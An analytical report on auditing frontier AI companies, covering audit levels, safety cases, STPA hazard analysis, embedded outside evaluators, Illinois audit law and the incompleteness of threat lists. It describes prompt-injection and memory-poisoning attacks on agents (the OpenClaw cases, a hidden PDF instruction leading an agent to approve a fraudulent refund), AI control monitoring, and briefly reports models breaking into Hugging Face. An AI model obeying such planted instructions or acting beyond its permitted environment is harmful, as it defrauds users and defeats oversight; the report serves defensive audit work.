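An auditor's findings about who can read the weights would depend on the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and mostly accept the company's account of its storage. An AAL-2 auditor would interview the engineers, sample the access logs and repeat some of the company's tests, but could miss a forgotten backup outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, including the backup, and would have monitoring to detect later changes. An AAL-4 auditor would not assume that the logs were genuine and would also check the hardware.

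In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not feasible with current technology. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

Under the proposal, audit conclusions at every level would expire. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. If a company changed its classifier every two weeks,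 an annual test would be out of date for 50 weeks of the year. But nobody has agreed how large a change should count as material, and a low threshold could make certificates lapse constantly.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", in which the auditor confirms that documents exist and the company learns to produce them. They would prefer auditors to work like penetration testers, who look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. They link the failures at Enron and Wirecard to financial auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients, and add that the profession's focus on procedure still risks missing systemic problems. They still want predefined criteria and a standard sequence of steps, but object to auditors relying on a fixed list alone.

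### What a safety case contains

To test a company's claims, an auditor needs to know what the claims are and why the company believes them. A safety case sets this out. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. One for model weights might contain the following.

- Claim: no employee acting alone can copy the weights out of the company.
- Argument: the weights exist only in the weight store and in the memory of the inference servers. The store releases them only after a second person approves, and the servers refuse all logins while they hold the weights.
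- Evidence: an inventory of every storage system, records of failed attempts to copy a dummy file from each type of account, and records of failed logins to the servers.

The word "only" matters most in the argument, because if a backup exists somewhere else, every test in the evidence could pass and the claim would still be false. An ordinary checklist might show that the two-person check works without stating the assumption that there are no other copies. With the safety case, the auditor knows to search for them. The auditor can also ask whether the second person is free to refuse, since a junior engineer might approve anything the head of the department requests.

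A safety case can still rest on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed this claim from outside, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Those employees knew the models well, but 16 opinions are weak support for a claim about catastrophe, especially when they all come from the company making it. METR could question this evidence because it had seen five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

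Companies can also write safety cases about misuse, though these need different evidence. Brundage and colleagues ultimately want a safety and security case for a whole organisation, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to build one.

### Hazards that come from bad instructions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find what such a case should cover. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst starts with a model of who or what directs each process and looks for instructions that could lead to harm. OpenAI's Control Room, which halts research jobs, can illustrate STPA's four steps.

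1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss might be damage to another organisation's computers. A hazard is a condition that could lead to it, such as an agent continuing to act outside its permitted environment.
2. Draw the control structure. Managers set rules for researchers, researchers start jobs, a monitor watches the jobs, and Control Room tells the inference engine to stop serving them. The diagram also includes the information that comes back, such as alerts and logs.
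3. Identify unsafe control actions. The analyst asks of each instruction whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. A halt order could come after an agent has started a harmful script, or somebody could lift it before finding the cause.
4. Find out how each could happen. The monitor might not receive a job's logs, or a researcher might assume that an automatic shutdown had worked. The analyst also asks why a system might fail to carry out a correct instruction. Each cause then suggests a protection and a test.

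In the third step of STPA, a structure with 20 control actions produces 80 questions. The 2014 checklist also had a layer for people, but its items paired each person or working relationship with a threat, such as identity theft. STPA also covers managers who give a correct instruction too late. Its fourth step should identify problems like the failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI on 20 September.

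In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a scenario from Korbak and colleagues' *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), in which an AI agent working inside a company might try to leak the company's data. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions and found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends using STPA to complement or check existing methods, such as model evaluations and emergency procedures.

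This evidence is encouraging but limited, since Mylius analysed a scenario on paper. The comparison was with unstructured analysis, so it doesn't show whether STPA finds more than a systematic threat list would. A list such as ATLAS has the advantage of including attacks that other people have discovered, whereas an STPA analyst has to think of the causes in the fourth step. Like the checklist, STPA also depends on a complete diagram.

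### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much more access during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from agents the companies used internally. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR published.

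On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

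Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a wider right than the October categories gave it. To avoid helping other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and described the important evidence it could not discuss. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

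OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms. Two of the groups published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Group | What it examines | Terms |
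|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
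| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale criticised the narrow scopes and said only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. No group can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

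Apollo Research can talk to employees OpenAI has approved and can ask to meet others, but it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

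Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, even though they are a main reason for auditing whole companies. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings and could act on them.

None of the four groups has announced customer misuse or theft of weights as its subject. OpenAI has started with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which mostly fall under unintended behaviour, one of the four risk categories in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The groups' work there may be valuable, but it will be of little help to an auditor looking for misuse or access-control gaps in a hosted deployment.

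### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes the central duty as "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks.

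The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages its internal use of models. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can insist on a review at its offices and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

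The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to conduct an audit, for instance how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how many dangerous requests a classifier may miss. The company sets that kind of threshold in its own framework. A developer that promised "appropriate filtering" would therefore find it easier to comply than one that promised to block 99 percent of test requests about biological weapons.

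The Act also covers only part of what people usually call misuse. In the Senate's version, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the definition appears to exclude a break-in in which a criminal supervises the model at each stage. It would also exclude most of the fraud that Anthropic has disrupted.

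### Why checklist users are not persuaded

Defenders of checklists can accept that auditors should look beyond one deployment and still object to open-ended audits. They can object to the cost, but it is not much of an obstacle for the companies covered by the Illinois law. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the audit. A shortage of qualified people is more serious. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". The news publisher CNHI reports that while the bill was before the Senate, Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor. Legislators then added rules on who qualifies.

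Open-ended audits are also hard to compare. Two auditors who follow leads for three months may examine different systems, and a company may get a worse report because it had a better auditor. Running the 60 calls in a permission table should give the same results whoever does it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Brundage and colleagues try to address this concern by asking auditors to record their methods and, where possible, to set their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, which would make those parts of an audit much like a checklist.

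Relying on an auditor's judgement also gives the company more opportunity to influence the outcome. An auditor who hopes to be invited back may hesitate over a critical finding, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access, and has yet to settle the terms of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

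The lack of agreed criteria is harder to overcome. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois senators that the bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet's members have an interest in lighter regulation, but Brundage and colleagues themselves acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, such as their independence and access, but not how safe a company has to be.

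An auditor with a company laptop and permission to ask difficult questions is more likely to find a forgotten copy of the model weights than one working through a checklist. They can then use existing security controls or RAND's five security levels to judge how well that copy is protected. If the auditor measures a classifier's error rate, however, they have no comparable standard for deciding whether the classifier should pass.

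## Is the list of threats complete enough?

In any audit, somebody has to decide which threats to look for. If a threat is missing from the list used to build a checklist, the checklist will have no item for it, so nobody will test for it.

### From 30 techniques to 101

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques, or methods of attack. The later counts in the table come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (a 2026 paper on the AI risks that insurers cover), ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*, and the data file that MITRE (2026) published in May.

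| ATLAS version | Release | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 |
| 5.5.0 | By May 2026 | 97 |
| 2026.05 | 27 May 2026 | 101 |

MITRE took more than four years to add 36 techniques and then eight months to add another 35. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives a total of 170 for August 2026, but this probably includes sub-techniques, which are variants of a technique. Version 5.5.0 already had 155 techniques and sub-techniques combined.

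Much of the recent growth in ATLAS came from a project that MITRE ran with 16 companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by the end of April, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. A company that revises its checklist once a year could fall about 12 releases behind. The 16 companies include banks, security firms, a hospital chain and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so ATLAS may be late to add threats that arise only where a company trains and stores a frontier model.

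AI has also begun to change ATT&CK, MITRE's older list. Its section on company networks had 216 techniques in October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). ThreatConnect reports that version 19 added nine more, all about AI. Version 20, released in October 2026, also added AI-related techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

Some of the new ATLAS entries describe old threats. MITRE has brought techniques over from ATT&CK, and in September 2025 it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" when agents replaced plugins as the main concern. Growth in the number of techniques therefore exaggerates how fast the dangers are multiplying, but it is a fair measure of how fast a checklist goes out of date. Suppose an auditor checked the eight-part deployment against the September 2025 version. By May there were 35 more techniques, and pairing each of them with each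 of the eight parts gives 280 possible items that the auditor never considered. Many of the pairs would make no sense, but somebody has to go through them to find out which.

MITRE gives auditors some help deciding where to start. Since September 2025, it has labelled a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

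### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four ways researchers had broken into it in the previous 15 days.

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Through them the researcher could read passwords and keys for connected applications, and then take over the container in which the agent ran.
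- On 26 January, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users share. They exploited flaws in the sharing site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and give an attacker control of the whole computer.
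- On 3 February, the security firm HiddenLayer used hidden text in a web page to plant instructions that the agent would read in every later session. An attacker could then send it commands from a distance.

The investigation added seven techniques to ATLAS. MITRE describes them as unique to OpenClaw but also reports that every technique in the investigation had already worked elsewhere. Both statements can be true if the seven were new to ATLAS but already known to attackers. Either way, a company that audited an OpenClaw installation in January had no checklist items for them.

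But the same company would have found several of the weaknesses with the September 2025 version, which already had entries for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, poisoning its memory and changing its settings. An auditor checking for credential theft would have opened the configuration file and seen the keys. OpenClaw therefore doesn't prove that lists always trail behind incidents.

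The case also shows that listing a threat doesn't guarantee a protection against it. MITRE's table of OpenClaw techniques lists the mitigation for three of them only as "Still Under Investigation". One of the three is changing an agent's settings, a technique that had been in ATLAS for five months. An auditor could have written a checklist item for it but would have had to leave the mechanism blank.

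### Attacks that take weeks

Lists compiled from incidents tend to over-represent attacks that somebody noticed quickly. Chu looked for attacks that take longer to notice by sorting 116 papers on agent security into a grid. The seven rows are the parts of an agent system that an attacker can target: the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, its outside suppliers, and the arrangements for holding people accountable. The four columns show when the harm occurs after an attack is planted: at once, later in the same session, in a later session, or at no predictable time, as when a backdoor in the weights stays inactive until triggered.

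Chu gives an example of the third kind. A customer sends a support agent a PDF receipt containing microscopic text that instructs the agent to remember to approve any future refund above $500 for a certain user without checks. The agent stores the instruction and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. A reviewer who read only one session's log would see just a routine ticket or a routine refund.

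Seven of the grid's 28 cells have no published defence. Chu counts documented attacks in three of them: unpredictably timed attacks on tools, unpredictably timed attacks on coordination between agents, and attacks through suppliers that take effect in a later session. That count looks too low, because Chu also describes published methods for planting backdoors in model weights, which belong in another of the seven cells.

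Researchers have also neglected slow attacks in general. Chu made 144 assignments of papers to cells, and a paper can belong to more than one cell. Only nine assignments fall in the six cells for slow attacks on coordination, suppliers and accountability, compared with about 31 if the assignments were spread evenly.

None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests an attack that lasts beyond one session. ATLAS has had an entry for memory poisoning since September 2025, so an auditor can easily add it to a checklist but has no public test for it. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting an instruction and checking for its effect. An auditor could plant a harmless instruction, such as a note telling the agent to end every refund message with a particular word.

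One person sorted all the papers and nobody checked the results independently, so Chu treats every cell count as uncertain by at least one, and a cell counted as empty may contain a paper. The search also left out most company advisories and hacker conference talks, and would have missed any defence that a company uses but has never written up. The lack of work on slow attacks is a safer conclusion than the emptiness of any one cell, because it rests on two whole columns and the benchmarks.

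### Tools, data and weights on four lists

An auditor could try to fill the gaps in one list with items from another. *MATRA* (2026), which presents a method for modelling attacks on agents, cites four lists that a company might combine: ATLAS, the top ten risks for agents from OWASP (a software security nonprofit), the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), and Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework.

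All four lists treat an agent's access to tools as a threat. OWASP has entries for misused tools and abused privileges, and ATLAS includes techniques for poisoning a tool and stealing the credentials it uses. All four also cover untrusted data, but at different stages. OWASP's agent list focuses on what reaches an agent while it runs, such as planted memories and compromised add-ons, whereas ATLAS also includes poisoned training data.

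The lists differ most on the theft of model weights. None of OWASP's ten agent risks is specifically about it, probably because most people who build agents use somebody else's model. ATLAS has one sub-technique for stealing AI intellectual property, including models, and another for extracting a model through its API. The CSA matrix has a group of controls for model security, but because it is a list of controls, the auditor has to work out which attack each one should stop. Cisco's framework comes closer than ATLAS to covering misuse because it includes harmful content as well as attacks on the system.

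ATLAS also leaves out attacks that AI systems carry out on their own, which matters for frontier companies. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a knowledge base of what adversaries do to AI systems, but no adversary had attacked OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OWASP's list has an entry for rogue agents, so a company that used both would at least have a heading for such an incident.

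Even when two lists share an entry, they may not cover the same attacks. Chu discusses two real incidents that would fall under "insecure plugin design" in OWASP's older list for language models. In one, a tool server secretly sent copies of emails to an attacker. In the other, a project file could make GitHub's Copilot run an attacker's code. Checking the supplier's software would help against the first, and isolating the tool's output would help against the second. An auditor who ticked off the label after testing only one defence would miss the other.

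Threat lists are least complete for prompt injection. ATLAS has one technique for it, with sub-techniques for direct, indirect and triggered injection. *SoK* (2026), a study of how attackers construct these prompts, treats the possible attacks as unbounded. It classifies the three sub-techniques as delivery channels, or ways the text reaches the model. Few of ATLAS's entries cover how the attacker words the text. A list can therefore include every known delivery channel and still leave out most injections.

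*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The highest-scoring framework, from OWASP's agent security project, covers 65.3 percent of the threats, and five threats appear in none of the frameworks.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the 193 threats. A language model drafted about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional carried out the first review. The researchers told the model to explain how each threat differed from those that NIST and others had already documented for single models. That instruction suits a study of multi-agent systems, but it also means that existing lists are measured against many threats they are likely to lack. Some of the 193 also overlap. For example, two entries both describe suggestions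 in a user's document that run tools without telling the user.

The main coverage figure is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues write that one framework covers 65.3 percent of all the threats, but also that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both statements can't be true if they use the same measure. Perhaps the percentage is an average score on their three-point scale, in which case it equals 1.96 out of 3, just under the 2 they expected as a minimum. The five threats that no framework mentions are easier to use, because an auditor can add them to a checklist.

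### How many threats people miss

Somebody also has to apply the list to a particular system, and people overlook threats even when the list includes the right type. Researchers measure this with precision, the share of reported threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that the team reported. Suppose a system has 50 real threats and a team reports 30, of which 24 are real. Its precision is 80 percent and its recall is 48 percent. The six false reports waste some time, but the 26 missed threats are left off the checklist.

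Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, treats low recall as one of three problems in threat analysis, along with heavy manual work and the gap between design diagrams and finished code. Two industrial case studies compared standard STRIDE, the list of six threat types that Xu and colleagues used, with a modified version called eSTRIDE. Teams using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats in the same time.

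Both versions start from the same six types, so the difference came from how the teams used them. The modified version adds security information to the system diagram and directs attention to the parts where an attack would matter most. The two case studies covered ordinary industrial systems, so they don't show how much an AI company would gain from the modified version, but they suggest that a company with a better list could still miss many threats because its staff went through the diagram in an inefficient order.

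Measured recall may also be too high, because it is calculated against a list of real threats that may be incomplete. In experiments with two versions of STRIDE, Tuma drew up the reference list and marked the participants' reports against it, so nobody lost marks for overlooking a threat that was missing from the list. Experts have less experience with new kinds of AI deployment, so their reference lists would probably have more gaps.

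### Estimating the threats on neither list

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many things nobody has found. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for threats. Suppose list A has 40 threats and list B has 30, and 20 threats are on both. List A contains 20 of B's 30 threats, or two thirds, so it probably contains about two thirds of all threats. In general, if the lists have *a* and *b* threats and share *m*, the estimated total is

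N = a × b / m

which here gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, which leaves an estimated 10 on neither.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a threat's presence on A makes it no more likely to be on B. This assumption fails if the compilers of B have read A. Suppose 10 of the 20 shared threats are on B only because its compilers copied them from A. The compilers then found 20 threats themselves, 10 of which are also on A. Since A contains only half of those 20, the estimated total is 40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

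| Threats copied from A to B | Found independently for B | Of these, also on A | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 120 | 70 |

To an outsider, the two lists look the same in all three cases, with the same length and the same 20 shared entries, but the number of missing threats could be 10 or 70. Copying makes the lists agree more, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many threats are missing.

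AI threat lists copy one another, usually for good reasons. When MITRE launched the ATLAS site, it imported 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques from ATT&CK. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counts 33 ATT&CK techniques that ATLAS cross-references. Shared names help security teams talk to each other, but the copying makes overlap between lists nearly useless as evidence that they are complete.

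Like copying between lists, differences in how well known threats are make the estimate of their total number too low. Everyone who compiles a list has heard of prompt injection, while an obscure fault in the way one company's servers share memory may be on no list, so the entries that lists share are mostly the well-known ones. Other errors make the estimate too high. If OWASP and MITRE describe the same threat under different names, a careless comparison counts it twice and understates the overlap. The method also assumes that the number of threats is fixed, but each new tool or add-on can bring new ones.

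A company could get a more useful estimate of the total number of threats by asking two teams to list the threats to the same deployment without consulting each other. The teams would still have read many of the same lists, so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum. If the teams found 50 threats between them, an estimate of 60 would be good reason to keep looking, but an estimate of 50 would be only weak evidence that they could stop.

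### The case for using an incomplete list

Defenders of checklists reply that ordinary security lists have never been complete either, yet they have made companies safer. MITRE is still adding techniques to ATT&CK, and nobody suggests ignoring the 216 it had in 2025 because later ones were missing.

Recent attacks strongly support this reply. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against American government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents work faster and reach more targets, but CISA finds that they use the same techniques as before against the same vulnerabilities. Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026) similarly quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. An organisation that had worked through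 an old, incomplete list would have been much better protected than one still waiting for a perfect list.

However, these were attacks by AI on ordinary networks. They are good evidence for the three quarters of the 199-item checklist that came from a list unrelated to AI, but little help in judging the 50 items added for AI, where the list is new and the attacks are changing quickly. Frontier companies also have to expect some of the world's most capable attackers, who have the resources to look for weaknesses that nobody has published.

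The reply is strongest when an item fails. If a contractor's account can read the weights, the company has a gap, however many other threats the list omits. Completeness matters much more when no item fails. An auditor who tested every item can report that the deployment has working protections against the threats in ATLAS 2026.05, but can't conclude that it is safe from the techniques MITRE added in June. Naming the version in the report is easy and shows readers how old the list is.

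A mitigation can also stop attacks that nobody has listed. For five techniques in its OpenClaw table, MITRE recommends restricting which tools an agent may call after it reads untrusted data. The same restriction would probably hinder a technique nobody has thought of, as long as the attacker still needed the agent to call a forbidden tool. An incomplete list is therefore another reason for auditors to prioritize permission checks over filters that look for known attacks.

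## Does a passed test show that a mechanism works?

When an auditor tests every item on a checklist and none fails, the value of that result depends on the tests. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary computer security, where companies have been passing security tests for decades and researchers have gone back to check what the passes meant.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Every business that handles payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Most online shops show that they meet it by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan every three months. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict the scans are by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and ordering scans from six commercial services.

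A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, but not the other six, such as plain-text passwords in the database. The researchers started with every flaw in place, fixed only what a service required, and ordered another scan to get the certificate. All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws.

| Service | On the industry's approved list | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified | Flaws found but left |
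|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Services 1 and 4 share a row because they use the same scanning system, although one charges $2,995 a year and the other $495.

Some flaws remained because the scanners missed them. None of the six services detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. All six also missed both SQL injection flaws, which were in login forms, where an attacker would probably look early. The system that services 1 and 4 share missed these flaws despite sending 147,038 requests to the shop.

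Other flaws survived because the services passed the shop despite finding them. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet. Under the industry's guidelines, this is an automatic failure, but only two services required the shop to fix it.

The best scanner also raised a false alarm when its SQL injection test flagged harmless code that let customers switch currencies. The researchers had to rewrite that code to get their certificate, but the two real injection flaws were still there.

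Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 non-disruptive tests on 1,203 live websites that take card payments. Of these, 1,031 sites, or 86 percent, had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but could not confirm it.

The 86 percent figure probably overstates how dangerous the sites were. The most common disqualifying violation, found on 760 sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether somebody had altered them, and an attacker needs some effort to exploit that. The researchers rated nine of the 17 tests as high severity. The failures on those nine tests add up to 334, so at most 28 percent of the sites had a high-severity violation. That is still a lot for businesses that supposedly pass a scan four times a year.

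### Problems that survive full compliance

Larger merchants also undergo on-site audits, which Rahaman and colleagues did not study. Auditors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and two months later a breach there exposed about 40 million payment cards. One case can't show how often audits go wrong, or whether the fault lay with the auditors, the company or the standard.

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for faults in the standards themselves. Six researchers read three American standards line by line, assumed that an organisation did exactly what each line required, and noted whatever would still leave it exposed. They found 148 problems and asked four experts who work with the standards to judge 49 of those problems.

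| Standard | Controls | Problems | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The tax standard, for instance, describes how to restore a system from a backup after an attack but does not require anyone to check the backup first. An organisation that followed it could reinstall the attacker's software. The same standard requires an inventory of devices but does not require anyone to compare it with the devices the organisation bought, so staff could list an intruder's machine as legitimate. The payment-card standard sets no deadline for fixing flaws found in a penetration test.

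The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems, but on different grounds. The two experts on the tax standard worked for New York City's cyber command and could check their own network. The other two could also confirm a problem because they had seen it in earlier work. The 49 problems were skewed toward those the researchers had rated as high or extremely high risk, including 25 of those 28 but only 24 of the other 120. The evidence against the power-grid standard is much weaker than the rest. The expert who judged it had helped write standards in the same family, and pointed out that others in that family reduce some of the risks.

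New York rejected one of the problems because the city always encrypts entire tax records, which the standard does not require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 40 security professionals, found that 37 worked for organisations that go beyond their mandatory standards. Only ten thought that compliance programmes were enough even for baseline security. A compliant organisation may therefore be safe because of measures that its auditor never examined, and another organisation with the same certificate may lack them.

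NIST and other bodies have insisted that nobody should use compliance programmes as audit checklists, but all four experts in the 2020 study had seen auditors go through a standard line by line.

### What it means to cover a technique

Companies also measure their defences against threat lists, often by the share of techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK that a security product covers. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines what this coverage consists of in three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, which watch a company's computers for signs of attack. The products use rules that describe suspicious behaviour, and the vendor labels each rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques.

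Each product had at least one rule for between 48 and 55 percent of the 191 techniques then on the list. A single rule counts as coverage, however weak it is. Counting only rules that the vendor rated as high risk reduced coverage to 25 percent for Splunk and 26 percent for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish that rating. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 for one technique, while about one technique in ten had just one rule.

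Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products, often for good reason. Of these, 21 had no effective method of detection, and others take place outside the company's computers, as when an attacker reads the staff's social media. A vendor that wanted to claim full coverage would have to write poor rules for these techniques.

The labels were inconsistent too. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known criminal group, for which at least two products had rules. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a label, and the labels matched completely for only one. All three products had rules for nine of the threats, and they shared four of the 141 labels attached to those nine.

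In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for detecting misuse of a Windows program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic's label implied that the attacker was controlling the computer remotely, while Splunk's implied that the attacker was stealing data. An investigator could reach a different conclusion about the same event depending on which product the company had bought.

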